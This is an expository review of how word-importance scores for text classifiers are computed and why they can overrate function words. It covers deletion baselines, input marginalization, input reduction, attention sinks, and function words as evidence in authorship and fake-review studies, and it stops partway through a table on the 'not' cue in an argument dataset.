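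Researchers who favour the mask token disagree about what is wrong with padding. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argues that training leaves the padding token's vector untouched, so it may lie close to some words by accident. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* suggests the problem may be that training did change the vector. The planted-token results only partly support the mask token. It clearly beat zeros in the film reviews, but padding did slightly better than the mask for one token and far worse for a pair. None of these baselines came close to the gradient norm on BERT.

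The problem is harder for models that predict the next word, as most large language models do. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask token as a baseline for a model that saw it throughout training, and points out that next-word models have no equivalent token from training. Zeros and padding are unfamiliar inputs to next-word models.

### What deletion changes besides the word

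Deleting a word removes its information and often leaves an odd sentence. The importance score is the sum of these two effects.

Suppose a classifier gives "the film is not good" a probability of 0.90 for "negative". Deleting "the" leaves "film is not good" and lowers that probability to 0.84, so the deletion score for "the" is 0.06.

One way to separate the lost information from the oddity is to replace "the" with other words that fit. A language model might consider "the" itself the most likely word in that position, with probability 0.7, followed by "this" with 0.2 and "a" with 0.1. If the classifier gives the three sentences 0.90, 0.89 and 0.85, the weighted average is

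$$0.7 \times 0.90 + 0.2 \times 0.89 + 0.1 \times 0.85 = 0.893$$

The new score for "the" is $0.90 - 0.893 = 0.007$. The other 0.053 of its deletion score came from comparing the sentence with a broken one instead of with natural alternatives.

"Not", unlike the previous word, keeps a high score. If the likely words in its place are "not" (0.3), "very" (0.4) and "so" (0.3), and the classifier gives the three sentences 0.90, 0.10 and 0.10, the weighted average is 0.34 and the score is 0.90 − 0.34 = 0.56. Both words are on the usual stop word lists.

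Articles and auxiliaries seem especially prone to this problem, since a sentence usually needs them and they carry little information about the label. An adverb such as "really" can often be removed without making the sentence ungrammatical. Content words can be grammatically necessary too, but removing a word such as "good" is likely to affect the importance score more through the lost information than through the odd grammar.

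The size of the effect also depends on how the classifier handles ungrammatical sentences. *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) describes a hypothetical classifier that labels every ungrammatical text negative. With this classifier, nearly any word whose deletion breaks the grammar gets a high importance score in a positive review, whatever the word means, and a score of zero in a negative review.

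In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) give an example from an actual classifier. The classifier gave the review "It's also, clearly, great fun" a probability of 0.979 for "positive". Replacing the second comma with the padding token lowered this to 0.890, so the comma had a score of 0.089, higher than the invented score for "the".

### Replacing words instead of deleting them

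Harbecke and Alt and Kim and colleagues proposed nearly the same remedy in 2020, independently of each other's results. Harbecke and Alt call it occlusion with language modelling, and Kim and colleagues call it input marginalization. Both average the classifier's output over the words that BERT considers likely in the gap:

$$R_i = F_y(X) - \sum_{w} p_{LM}(w \mid X_{\setminus i})\, F_y(X_{i \to w})$$

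Here $X_{i \to w}$ is the text with word $w$ in position $i$, and $p_{LM}$ is the language model's probability for that word. Harbecke and Alt draw random replacements, while Kim and colleagues go through every word with a probability above 0.00001. They had an average of 791 candidates per position, out of a vocabulary of 30,522, so their method is much slower than deletion. Kim and colleagues also compare log odds, $\log_2(p/(1-p))$, instead of probabilities.

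Harbecke and Alt applied their score to RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on three tasks and measured how well it agreed with other scores. Its average correlation with plain deletion was 0.60 for natural language inference and 0.52 for film reviews. It was only 0.25 on CoLA, where the task is to decide whether a sentence is grammatical, so a deletion that breaks the grammar changes the correct label. Their score's correlation with gradient times input was practically zero on all three tasks.

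These figures show that replacement changes the scores considerably, but not that it makes them more faithful. Harbecke and Alt argue mainly from theory and say that no general test of explanations exists. They also propose a second score, the standard deviation of the output across the replacements. This score doesn't depend on the word actually in the text, so it measures how sensitive the output is to that position, much as the gradient norm does. Even so, its correlation with the size of the gradient was only 0.29 to 0.37.

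Kim and colleagues looked more directly at uninformative words by comparing their method, input marginalization, with replacement by padding. They used film reviews in which human annotators had marked individual words as positive, negative or neutral. Padding often gave high scores to punctuation and to "to". Over 500 explanations, neutral words had an average score of 0.175 with padding and 0.053 with input marginalization. In positive reviews, 72% of positive words reached the top ten with input marginalization, compared with 64% with padding.

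That is the clearest evidence that the method of removing a word can push neutral words up. But the neutral group includes more than function words, and the test assumes that a good classifier ignores every word in the group. The test favors plausible explanations, and a score that made every predictable word look unimportant would also pass.

### Whose behaviour does the new score describe?

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, object that input marginalization does exactly this. The original word is normally among the candidates, and putting it back changes nothing. The formula for $R_i$ can therefore be rewritten as

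$$R_i = (1 - p_i)\,\big(F_y(X) - \bar{F}_i\big)$$

where $p_i$ is the language model's probability for the original word and $\bar{F}_i$ is the classifier's average output over all the other candidates. In the invented example, the score for "not" is $0.7 \times 0.80 = 0.56$. For "the" it is $0.3 \times 0.023 = 0.007$. The first factor comes entirely from the language model, so a predictable word gets a low score however strongly the classifier relies on it.

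Pham and colleagues show how severe this can be with a sentence about hot air balloons, in which BERT gave "hot" a probability of 0.9997. The score of "hot", measured in probability, therefore cannot exceed 0.0003. It stayed near zero each of the three times they replaced the weights in the classifier's final layer with random ones. BERT's first guess for a missing word was right 49% of the time in film reviews and 65% in longer texts. Function words are often the easiest to guess. For example, BERT gave "of" a probability of 0.9999 and "a" a probability of 0.9993 in the phrase "in front of a large crowd".

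Deletion can raise the importance scores of function words and resampling can lower them, so a near-zero score for "of" is not evidence that the classifier ignores it.

Another result from Kim and colleagues supports the objection, although they present it as an argument for better language models. They first trained BERT's word prediction on film reviews, which made "film" and "movie" easier to predict. In their example, the score of "film" fell from 0.256 to 0.007 and that of "movie" from 0.631 to 0.321, even though the classifier had not changed.

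Pham and colleagues also question whether resampling finds important words any better than deletion. Kim and colleagues had replaced the top-scoring words with BERT's suggestions and measured how fast the prediction fell, and their resampling method did better. Pham and colleagues reproduced that result, but deletion did better when they deleted the top-scoring words instead. In both tests, the better score was the one that removes words the same way the test does.

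They then removed the highest-scoring 10% of words from all the texts and trained new classifiers on the rest. Accuracy fell from 92.6% to 74.6% with deletion scores and to 76.2% with resampling, compared with 89.2% when they removed random words. The small advantage of deletion disappeared when they removed more words or filled the gaps with BERT's suggestions. So both scores rank informative words highly, and resampling shows no overall benefit. However, training new classifiers reveals more about the information in the texts than about what the original classifier used.

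The best reply to the objection is that every removal score compares the text with an altered version, and leaving a gap is no more neutral than filling it with a likely word. Harbecke and Alt describe their score as the value of the information a word adds, so if the rest of the sentence already makes "hot" certain, zero is the correct score. But an attacker needs to know whether the classifier would react if "hot" changed, and the score doesn't measure that.

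Another possible reply is to leave the original word out of the average. In the invented example, this gives "the" a score of 0.023, still less than half its deletion score. Pham and colleagues point out that only absurd replacements would remain for a word such as "hot", so the odd sentences would return. The correction therefore helps most with function words that have natural alternatives, such as "the" and "this", and least where grammar or a fixed phrase allows only one word.

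### Training the classifier on incomplete texts

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, change the classifier rather than make the altered texts more natural. They argue that the model never learned in training how to respond to a text with a word removed, so its response depends partly on chance, such as its random initial weights. This differs from the usual complaint that deletion confuses missing information with strange input, because they say that for a given trained model, removing the word is undoubtedly what caused the drop in probability.

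Their example is a classifier of single words, where a word is removed by replacing it with the mask token. The score for "superb" is the output for "superb" minus the output for a lone mask. No training example constrained the output for a lone mask, so two equally accurate classifiers could give different outputs for it. Readers expect the score to reflect what the model learned from its data, but part of it depends on this unconstrained output.

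Hase and colleagues compared five ways to remove words from the inputs of BERT and RoBERTa. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and measured how far accuracy fell, treating a smaller fall as a sign that the input was less unusual for the model. Replacing words with the mask token, or making the network ignore their positions, lowered accuracy least. Deleting words lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on film reviews by up to 4.7 points more than the best method did, and setting their vectors to zero lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.5 points more.

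Averaging over likely replacements was regularly more than ten points worse than the best method. This is surprising, because likely replacements should produce the most natural texts. Accuracy may be a poor measure of how unnatural a text is here. If half the words of a negative review are missing, a language model may well fill the gaps with praise. Accuracy then falls because the classifier correctly changes its label, even though the new text is ordinary.

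Hase and colleagues' own solution is to add a second copy of every training text, with at least half of its words removed at random and the label unchanged. Accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but the classifiers became up to 22.9 points more accurate on incomplete texts, and the differences between the removal methods almost vanished. Removing the words chosen as most important also lowered the model's confidence less than before, which suggests that part of the drop in ordinary models came from unfamiliar input.

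The solution is limited for studying attacks because it produces a different classifier, which may rely on different words, while an attacker can't change the target classifier.

Pham and colleagues found that deleting one token lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy by only 3.5 points on film reviews and 1.1 on long passages, and they doubt that single deletions need a remedy. But accuracy changes only when predicted labels change. If deleting "the" lowered the classifier's confidence by 0.06 without changing the label, the word could still rank above several content words. Input reduction, which keeps removing words until few are left, produces texts much less like those the classifier was trained on.

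### LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP remove many words at once, so they produce stranger texts. A typical LIME variant is missing about half the original words. Pham and colleagues found that accuracy on such variants was lower than on the original texts, by 16.4 points for film reviews and 25.7 points for natural language inference. Some of that drop comes from missing information, but LIME still fits its linear model mostly to texts unlike any in the classifier's training data.

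SHAP scores a word by adding it to different subsets of the other words, and it gives each subset size equal weight. In a 20-word review, the comparison that removes only that word from the full text gets 5% of the weight. The other 95% goes to comparisons in which other words are missing too. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected in 2017 that unfamiliar combinations like these could create artefacts in Shapley-based scores.

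This doesn't necessarily push function words up. When half the sentence is already missing, removing "the" as well may barely make it odder, and LIME's constant term can absorb the effect of oddity that all the variants share. That would fit the moderate stop word shares of LIME and SHAP on DistilBERT. Both scores may be unreliable for other reasons without any particular bias towards "the". *Explanation Bias is a Product* measures such biases directly for six methods.

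The choice of placeholder affects LIME too. On BERT, Bastings and colleagues usually got better results with the unknown-word token than with the mask token, and deleting words was worse on average than using a placeholder. They suggest this is because the unknown-word token appeared during fine-tuning, whereas the mask token appeared only during pretraining.

Filling the gaps with BERT's suggestions seems to help more when several words are deleted at once than when only one is. Pham and colleagues did this for LIME, then removed the top-ranked 30% of words and trained new classifiers. Accuracy fell to 70.8%, compared with 77.5% for ordinary LIME, so the filled-in version had found more of the informative words. Its agreement with human annotators did not improve. For SHAP, Harbecke and Alt warn that a language model's errors could grow as it fills more gaps at once.

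## Do classifiers themselves depend on function words?

A high importance score for a function word can also be correct. If removing "did" from a question changes a classifier's output, the classifier depends on the word in at least that sense, even if this seems odd to a reader. One way to look for such cases is to remove words from the text and see which remaining ones are enough to keep the prediction.

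### Input reduction

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, called this procedure input reduction. A program scores every word, removes the lowest-scoring one, and repeats this with the remaining words for as long as the prediction stays the same. Feng and colleagues estimated the deletion score with gradient times input, which is faster to compute, and report that this removed the same words as the full calculation. To find the shortest possible remainder, they also had the program try several removal orders in parallel, choosing among up to five of the lowest-scoring words at each step.

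The experiments covered three tasks: answering a question about a paragraph (the SQuAD dataset), natural language inference (SNLI), and answering a question about a photo (VQA). They shortened only one of each task's two inputs, which was the question in SQuAD and VQA and the second sentence in SNLI. The models were neural networks that predate BERT.

One SQuAD paragraph says that Nikola Tesla spent an investor's money on his Colorado Springs experiments. When the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", the model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. In SNLI, "there are vehicles" was reduced to "are", and the model still predicted that it followed from "trucks racing". Other inputs were reduced to content words, such as "dancing" or "sleeping". The reduced inputs averaged 2.3 words in SQuAD and VQA and 1.5 in SNLI.

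Feng and colleagues then gave crowdworkers 200 examples per task that the model had classified correctly. One group saw the original texts and another saw the reduced ones. In a further test, the researchers showed workers two shortened versions of the same length, one from input reduction and one with words removed at random, and asked which they preferred.

| Task | Human score, original | Human score, reduced | Preferred reduced to random |
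|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 31.7 | 53.7% |
| SNLI, follows | 76.4 | 27.7 | 42.3% |
| SNLI, neither | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.6% |
| SNLI, contradicts | 76.2 | 60.6 | 49.9% |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 | 61.6% |

The SQuAD scores measure word overlap with the correct answer, and the others are percentages of correct answers. The model's own score on the reduced texts is 100% because the program stops before the prediction changes.

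Feng and colleagues conclude that the reduced texts look close to random to human readers. That seems slightly too strong for SNLI, where workers averaged 47% accuracy on them, compared with 33% for guessing among three labels. For example, "sleeping" does contradict a sentence about a man adjusting dials, though nobody could defend the answer to a question reduced to "did" in the same way.

These results describe the model rather than the attribution score, because anyone can give the network the question "did" and observe its answer and confidence without choosing a gradient or baseline. Feng and colleagues attribute the results to overconfidence, since training does not teach the network to give low confidence on out-of-distribution inputs such as fragments.

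The example shows that the network can return the same answer without "Tesla", "spend" and "money". It doesn't show that "did" produced the answer to the full question. Input reduction leaves the paragraph intact, and the network might return "Colorado Springs experiments" for any one-word question, or for an empty one.

In another example, the question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", about a paragraph that gives different practice grounds for two teams. "Broncos" had the lowest score of all the words, so it was removed first, followed by "the" and "for". Without the team's name, the question no longer had a definite answer, but the model's confidence stayed around 0.9. The model failed here by ignoring a content word it should have used.

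The scores also changed greatly as the program removed words. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, "advertisement" had the highest deletion score at one step and the lowest at the next, after the program removed one other word. A correct deletion score for "the" therefore applies to one exact text and may not hold after the first edit.

Feng and colleagues could reduce the problem by training the models further. They kept the usual objective and added a term for the reduced texts $\tilde{x}$:

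$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log f(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x}} H\big(f(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})\big)$$

Here $f(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the correct label, and $H$ is the entropy, which is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly over the labels. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.001 or less. The average SQuAD remainder grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words. For example, the remainder "did" became "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52. Training on randomly shortened texts did not have this effect. Accuracy on ordinary texts barely changed on any of the three tasks.

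The tasks therefore did not require the original behaviour, which makes it a model artefact. But it was not specific to one set of weights. When Feng and colleagues gave 150 reduced SNLI sentences to a network with a different design, it predicted the same label as the first network 81.3% of the time. Both networks had learned from the same labelled sentences, so the data may be partly responsible.

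The evidence for ordinary text classification is weaker. Feng and colleagues mention similar results for sentiment analysis, where the model has no second input to rely on, but they give no figures.

### Removing one word class at a time

A more direct approach is to delete words of one part of speech and see how often the label changes. Samadi and Sullivan (2024), in *Evaluating Text Classification Robustness to Part-of-Speech Adversarial Examples*, did this with a convolutional network trained on reviews. In a pilot, they made 100 copies of each of 990 film reviews and removed ten random words from every copy. This changed the classifier's output for 12,873 of the 99,000 copies, or 13%. Of those 12,873 copies, 81.7% had lost at least one noun, 77.5% at least one verb, 68.8% at least one pronoun and 68.4% at least one adjective.

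Samadi and Sullivan take this as a sign that these four classes matter most. But the figures, like counts of stop words in a top five, depend heavily on how common each class is. A class that makes up 11% of all words would appear in 69% of random sets of ten words. The pilot would need a comparison of successful and unsuccessful attacks to separate a class's importance from its frequency.

For the main experiments they dropped pronouns, on the grounds that people use them much like nouns, and removed only nouns, verbs and adjectives. They made 100 altered copies of each of 100 reviews. A second network, trained to predict which deletions would fool the classifier, then picked the 100 most promising copies. Accuracy on these copies, when the program could remove words from all three classes, was as follows:

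| Share of words removed | IMDB films | Amazon products | Yelp businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (full test set) | 97% | 91% | 92% |
| 1% | 54% | 85% | 81% |
| 5% | 73% | 70% | 55% |
| 10% | 62% | 58% | 18% |
| 15% | 61% | 43% | 15% |

The classifier is clearly vulnerable to the loss of a few well-chosen content words. On IMDB, removing 1% of the words did more damage than removing 15%. Samadi and Sullivan attribute this to the importance of particular words, but chance may be enough to explain it. The 100 selected copies could include many versions of the same few reviews, and even with 100 unrelated reviews, the result would be uncertain by about five points either way.

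They conclude that the network is biased towards verbs, nouns and adjectives. But they never removed function words in the main experiments, so those experiments can't support a comparison with function words.

### Removing only stop words

In *Looking for the Inner Music*, Hicke and Mimno (2025) made the missing comparison for two larger models, Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 XL. They fine-tuned the models to identify the author or genre of single sentences of 20 to 50 words from novels. The models picked the right author out of 27 more than half the time, and the right genre out of five more than 70% of the time. Hicke and Mimno then replaced every word on NLTK's stop word list with a placeholder and tested the models on novels that were not in the training data.

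Masking stop words and shuffling the word order reduced accuracy sharply, and by more than removing capitals, punctuation or proper nouns. But when Hicke and Mimno masked the same number of randomly chosen words in each sentence, accuracy fell further, by about another 8% for Llama and 0.5% for Flan-T5. The drop from masking stop words is therefore weak evidence that the models rely heavily on them. The random sets must have included many stop words too, so the difference in effect between masking stop words and masking other words is probably larger than these figures.

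They also masked nine kinds of stop word separately. In the author task, the drop in accuracy depended almost entirely on how many words they masked, with correlations stronger than −0.9 between that number and accuracy. The genre task had some exceptions. Masking pronouns lowered Flan-T5's accuracy more than expected, and masking conjunctions did the same to Llama's.

This is the best evidence on fine-tuned large models, and it suggests that a single stop word typically matters less to them than another word does, but that all the stop words together matter a lot. But Hicke and Mimno ran the experiment only once, and Llama could name the author of 33% of the excerpts before any fine-tuning, so part of masking's effect may have been to stop it from recognising books it had memorised. The task is also unusual because an author's use of "upon" or "she" can be genuine evidence for the label.

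One can also retrain a classifier without stop words, although this reveals more about the texts than about the original model. *Stop Removing Stopwords* (2026) did this for judicial opinions with a classifier that counts short word sequences, using the stop word lists from scikit-learn, NLTK and spaCy. Every estimate moved towards worse performance, but the paper does not claim to have shown real harm.

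The earlier *LLM-Microscope* figures for prompted models came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. *LLM-Microscope* also tested models on BABILong, where the model has to find a few facts in about 4,000 tokens of mostly irrelevant text. In one condition, GPT-4o chose which stop words and punctuation marks to remove and was told to leave the meaning unchanged.

| Model | Full text | No articles | No stop words | GPT-4o's selection removed |
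|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.420 | 0.386 | 0.334 | 0.387 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.373 | 0.368 | 0.324 | 0.312 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.388 | 0.389 | 0.331 | 0.360 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.366 | 0.348 | 0.326 | 0.308 |

Removing all stop words lowered every score. Removing only "a", "an" and "the" made no difference to Llama 3 8B and little to Mistral, so these models depend little on articles on this task.

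*LLM-Microscope* treats the last column as evidence that even seemingly irrelevant words matter. For Mistral and Qwen, however, GPT-4o's cautious selection lowered scores more than removing every stop word and punctuation mark, which left scores of 0.314 and 0.322. This is hard to explain by the missing words alone, and GPT-4o may have made other changes while copying out such long texts. The comparison also lacks a random-deletion condition, so it can't show that stop words matter more than other words, and Hicke and Mimno's result suggests they don't.

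### Why attention collects on words of little meaning

Why would a network react at all to losing words that carry so little meaning? Part of the answer may lie in how transformers combine words. In every layer, each position $i$ collects information from the others as a weighted average:

$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

The vector $v_j$ is what position $j$ passes on, $s_{ij}$ measures how well positions $i$ and $j$ match, and $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight. The weights always sum to one, so the full weight is distributed across the text even when nothing in it matches well.

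In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that attention in language models such as Llama 2 goes mostly to the first few tokens, whatever they are. They call these tokens attention sinks. In most layers of Llama 2 7B, the first of 4,096 tokens often received more than half of the last token's attention. They attribute this to the first tokens being visible to every later position, which makes it easy for models to learn to put unneeded attention there.

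"Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks" tested whether it matters which tokens come first by limiting how much of a book Llama 2 13B could see. With only the latest 1,024 tokens, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, was 5,158. With the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, it was 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks raised it only to 5.60. In this test, the model needed some tokens at the start of the text, but their content made little difference.

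A small invented example shows what this means for importance scores. Suppose one part of a network gives "the" an attention weight of 0.9 and "awful" a weight of 0.1, and the two words pass on the numbers 0.01 and −3. The output is

$$0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times (-3) = -0.291$$

"The" receives nine times as much attention as "awful" but contributes only 0.009 to the output. Deleting "the" moves all the attention weight to "awful" and changes the output from −0.291 to −3. If a placeholder receives the same weight as "the" and has the same value of 0.01 before weighting, the output stays at −0.291. The deletion score for "the" is therefore large and correct, since deleting it does change the output, but the network makes almost no use of the word itself and depends only on having something in that position to absorb the weight.

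It is unclear how often this affects function words in ordinary classifiers. The sinks that Xiao and colleagues studied are at the start of the text. In BERT, they found the same pattern at the separator token that marks the end of a sentence, based on attention maps for one example sentence. An article such as "the" may not be a sink in the middle of a review, but it could become one if it opens the text and the model adds no marker before it.

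Hicke and Mimno may have seen something like this in Flan-T5. Many of the tokens whose attention was most typical of wrong answers were capitalised words, probably the first words of sentences, and many of these were stop words. They suggest that the model's attention collects on these words when it is uncertain. They also found that rare words had the highest average attention, while the most common words in the corpus had the highest total attention, so ranking words by total attention would favour function words.

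### What a network stores at function words

Some of the attention to function words is warranted. *LLM-Microscope* also measured how much context a function word's vector contains. It combined a token's vectors from all layers of a language model into one and trained a copy of the model to reconstruct the preceding text from that single vector. A better reconstruction means that the vector contains more context.

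In the OPT, Phi and Llama models tested on fragments of Wikipedia articles, reconstruction worked best from the vectors of determiners, prepositions and punctuation, and worst from those of nouns and adjectives. This may be because a noun's vector also has to represent the noun itself, which leaves less room for other information, whereas "the" has little meaning of its own to represent.

The result doesn't show that the model uses what it stores there. A second network can often learn to recover information that the first one doesn't use. Even if a classifier does use information about "awful" stored at the position of "the", replacing "the" could leave the label unchanged. High attention at a token therefore doesn't show that the input word at that position caused the label.

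### The word or its position?

If function words matter partly as places to put attention or store context, deleting them should do more damage than hiding which words they are. Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026) made a similar comparison in *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on Wikipedia text and tested whether the models preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. They either deleted all the function words from the test sentences or left them in place but blocked all attention to and from them.

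Deleting function words lowered accuracy more than blocking them did. Yang and colleagues conclude that the positions of function words help the model even when their content is unavailable. Deletion also leaves unnatural sentences, which could explain the same result.

They also trained models on altered versions of English. In one version, they replaced each function word with a different one chosen at random. Deleting function words hurt models trained on this text much less than models trained on normal English. So a network learns to depend on function words to the extent that they are informative in its training text. All of these results concern grammar, where function words are obviously useful, and a sentiment classifier may have less reason to rely on them.

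In models that match images with captions, function words seem to create a weakness. Tian, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, attacked these models with tiny changes to the images. Removing function words from the captions made the attacks less successful, while removing verbs or adjectives did not. Removing function words also reduced accuracy on unaltered images the least.

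Tian and colleagues then built a defence that subtracts the attention between function words and the image. Averaged over the attacks, it lowered success rates by 18%, 13% and 53% on three models, with accuracy losses below 1%. The gain was less reliable when the attacker anticipated the defence and masked function words while preparing the image. On the TCL model, this attack succeeded more often with the defence than without it in three of four settings. Because the attacker alters only the image, the results don't show that changing "the" in a review would fool a text classifier.

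The most informative test for that purpose would replace function words with other function words, such as "the" with "this" throughout a set of reviews, and compare the effect with that of equally small changes to content words. No such test on a prompted large language model seems to have appeared by October 2026. Hicke and Mimno's masking experiment comes closest among fine-tuned models, but their placeholder was an unfamiliar token, and the models had to recognise literary style rather than opinions.

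## When do function words carry real information about the label?

A classifier that depends on a function word may be right to do so. In "the film is not good", the word "not" helps make the review negative. In authorship attribution, a writer's habit of using "upon" instead of "on" is evidence of who wrote the text, whatever its topic. But if the writers of the training texts happened to use "not" more often under one label, relying on the word can help a classifier on those texts and make it fail on others. An importance score may be high in any of these cases, so judging whether the reliance is justified requires knowing the task and where the texts came from.

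### Words that decide the label

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, use two probabilities to describe how a word relates to the correct label. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if another word that fits the context replaced this one:

$$PN = P\big(Y(X_i \neq x_i) \neq y \;\big|\; X_i = x_i,\, X_{-i} = x_{-i},\, Y = y\big)$$

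Here $Y(X_i \neq x_i)$ is the correct label after the replacement, and $X_{-i}$ stands for all the other words. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that putting the word into a text with a different label would change the text's label to the one in question.

In the earlier example "the film is not good", replacing "not" with "very" or "so" makes the review positive, so the necessity of "not" for the negative label is close to 1. Its sufficiency is much lower. For example, adding "not" to "the plot is simple but the film is superb" gives "the plot is not simple but the film is superb", which is still positive. The necessity and sufficiency of "the" are both practically zero.

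Necessity is close to what input marginalization calculates, but it uses the correct label instead of the classifier's output and leaves out the original word. Joshi and colleagues conclude that even an ideal model has to rely on negation. A model goes wrong only if it ignores the other words and predicts "negative" whenever "not" appears.

That kind of mistake is hard to test for. Replacing "not" should change the prediction, so a changed prediction doesn't indicate a fault. The tester has to keep "not" and change other words, which may cause errors of their own. Joshi and colleagues show this with another cue, word overlap between two sentences. RoBERTa was right on 93.6% of ordinary sentence pairs that share most of their words but where one sentence doesn't follow from the other. It was right on only 56.2% of a specially written set of such pairs, perhaps because that set contains constructions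 that were rare in training.

A four-phrase training set from Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, shows what a stop word filter can do to negation:

| Phrase | Label | After filtering with NLTK's list |
|---|---|---|
| very good | positive | good |
| very bad | negative | bad |
| not good | negative | good |
| not bad | positive | bad |

NLTK's stop word list contains both "very" and "not". Removing them reduces "very good" and "not good" to "good", and "very bad" and "not bad" to "bad". Each remaining word is then positive once and negative once, so no classifier can do better than guessing on these four phrases. Real reviews contain more evidence than two words, so removing stop words should hurt accuracy less there.

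Conjunctions can decide a label too. If the task is to detect causal claims, replacing "because" with "although" in "the match ended early because it rained" removes the causal claim. In another task, the same word can correlate with the label only by chance, as "because" does in one of the datasets below.

### The Federalist Papers

Function words have long helped to identify authors. The best-known case is the Federalist Papers, 85 essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published under a shared pseudonym in 1787 and 1788 to support the United States Constitution. Hamilton and Madison left conflicting lists of who wrote which papers. Both credited Hamilton with 51 papers and Madison with 14, but Madison also claimed 12 that Hamilton had attributed to himself or, in one case, to Jay.

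Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, used word counts to settle whether Hamilton or Madison wrote the 12 disputed Federalist papers. They concentrated on function words because a writer's use of "by" or "upon" depends less on the subject than the use of "army" or "tax" does. According to Jeong and Rockova (2025), in *From Small to Large Language Models*, average sentence length did not distinguish the two men, but the function words pointed to Madison for all 12 papers. The evidence was somewhat weaker for numbers 55 and 56, which contain few of the words that distinguish the two writers.

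A simplified version with invented rates shows how such evidence adds up. Suppose Hamilton would use "upon" six times on average in a paper of a certain length, and Madison 0.5 times. If the word turns up independently at these rates, a paper with $x$ occurrences changes the log-odds of Hamilton against Madison by

$$x \ln\frac{6}{0.5} - (6 - 0.5)$$

A paper without "upon" gives −5.5, or odds of about 245 to 1 for Madison. One occurrence gives −3.0, or about 20 to 1. Here the strongest evidence is the absence of a word. Deletion and gradient scores rank only the words that are present, so they would not capture this evidence.

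This evidence is legitimate even though "upon" has a necessity of zero, meaning that replacing it with "on" does not change who wrote the paper. Necessity suits tasks like sentiment classification, where the words determine the label, but in authorship attribution the author determines the words.

Chapter summaries of Mosteller and Wallace's later book, reproduced by the bookseller Booktopia, also list "while" and "enough" as markers of Hamilton's writing and "whilst" as a marker of Madison's. SpaCy's stop word list includes "while", "upon" and "enough" but not "whilst", so filtering with it would remove three of Hamilton's markers and keep Madison's.

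The method has carried over to other authors better than the individual words. *Detecting multiple authorship of United States Supreme Court legal decisions* (2011) started from Mosteller and Wallace's list of 70 function words but dropped seven, including "upon", because they were too rare in the judgments. Adding or removing a few such words changed the results very little. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) still describes function words as central to authorship studies, although researchers have no agreed list and often use the 100 or 200 most frequent words instead.

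Jeong and Rockova compared function word counts with embeddings from BERT, GPT and Llama models. They tested each classifier by leaving out one paper of known authorship at a time. The best results came from a small statistical model that reduced the function word counts to a few underlying patterns. With GPT embeddings, the predicted probabilities for Hamilton's and Madison's papers overlapped considerably. The comparison used few papers and mostly general-purpose embeddings, so it doesn't show that large models fail to capture style. Hicke and Mimno's fine-tuned models did recognise authors from single sentences.

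### Pronouns in fake hotel reviews

It is less clear whether function words reveal deception. *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (Ott, Choi and colleagues, 2011) compared 400 five-star TripAdvisor reviews of 20 Chicago hotels with 400 fake ones, each written by a different crowdworker for a dollar. Three students who judged 160 of the reviews were right 53% to 62% of the time. The best classifier, a support vector machine that used words, word pairs and psychological word categories, was right 89.8% of the time.

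A simpler classifier that used only the frequency of each part of speech still reached 73.0% accuracy. Possessive pronouns had the largest weight of any word class and counted towards "fake". In the best classifier, "my" and "I" were among the 15 strongest signs of a fake review, while "on" was among the strongest signs of a genuine one. Ott and colleagues link words such as "on", "floor" and "location" to liars' difficulty in describing spatial details.

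Earlier research had found that liars use "I" less, supposedly to distance themselves from the lie. Ott and colleagues suggest that the writers of their fake reviews used it more to make the reviews credible. The difference could also come from who wrote the reviews. Crowdworkers wrote all the fake ones and TripAdvisor users who had posted before wrote all the supposedly genuine ones, so any difference between the two groups' writing would look like a sign of deception. Ott and colleagues tested the classifiers on reviews of unseen hotels, but not on reviews by a new group of writers.

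So "my" could be a sign of lying, or just of a crowdworker imagining a holiday. Lai and colleagues later found that pronouns did not always rank highly in this kind of task, which is another reason for caution.

### Cues left by the people who wrote the data

In some datasets, a function word predicts the label mainly because of how people produced the texts. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) studied a task where the classifier is given a claim, a reason and two possible assumptions, and has to pick the assumption that makes the reason support the claim. For example, if the claim is "you should take an umbrella" and the reason is "it is raining", the right assumption is "it is bad to get wet" and the wrong one is "it is good to get wet".

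BERT's best run got 77% of these right, three points below people without training. Niven and Kao suspected that it was using single words. They measured each word's coverage, the share of examples where it occurs in only one of the two assumptions, and its productivity, the share of those examples where that assumption is correct. The strongest single word was "not":

| Part of the dataset | Productivity of "not" | Coverage of "not" | Accuracy of the "not" rule |
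|---|---|---|---|
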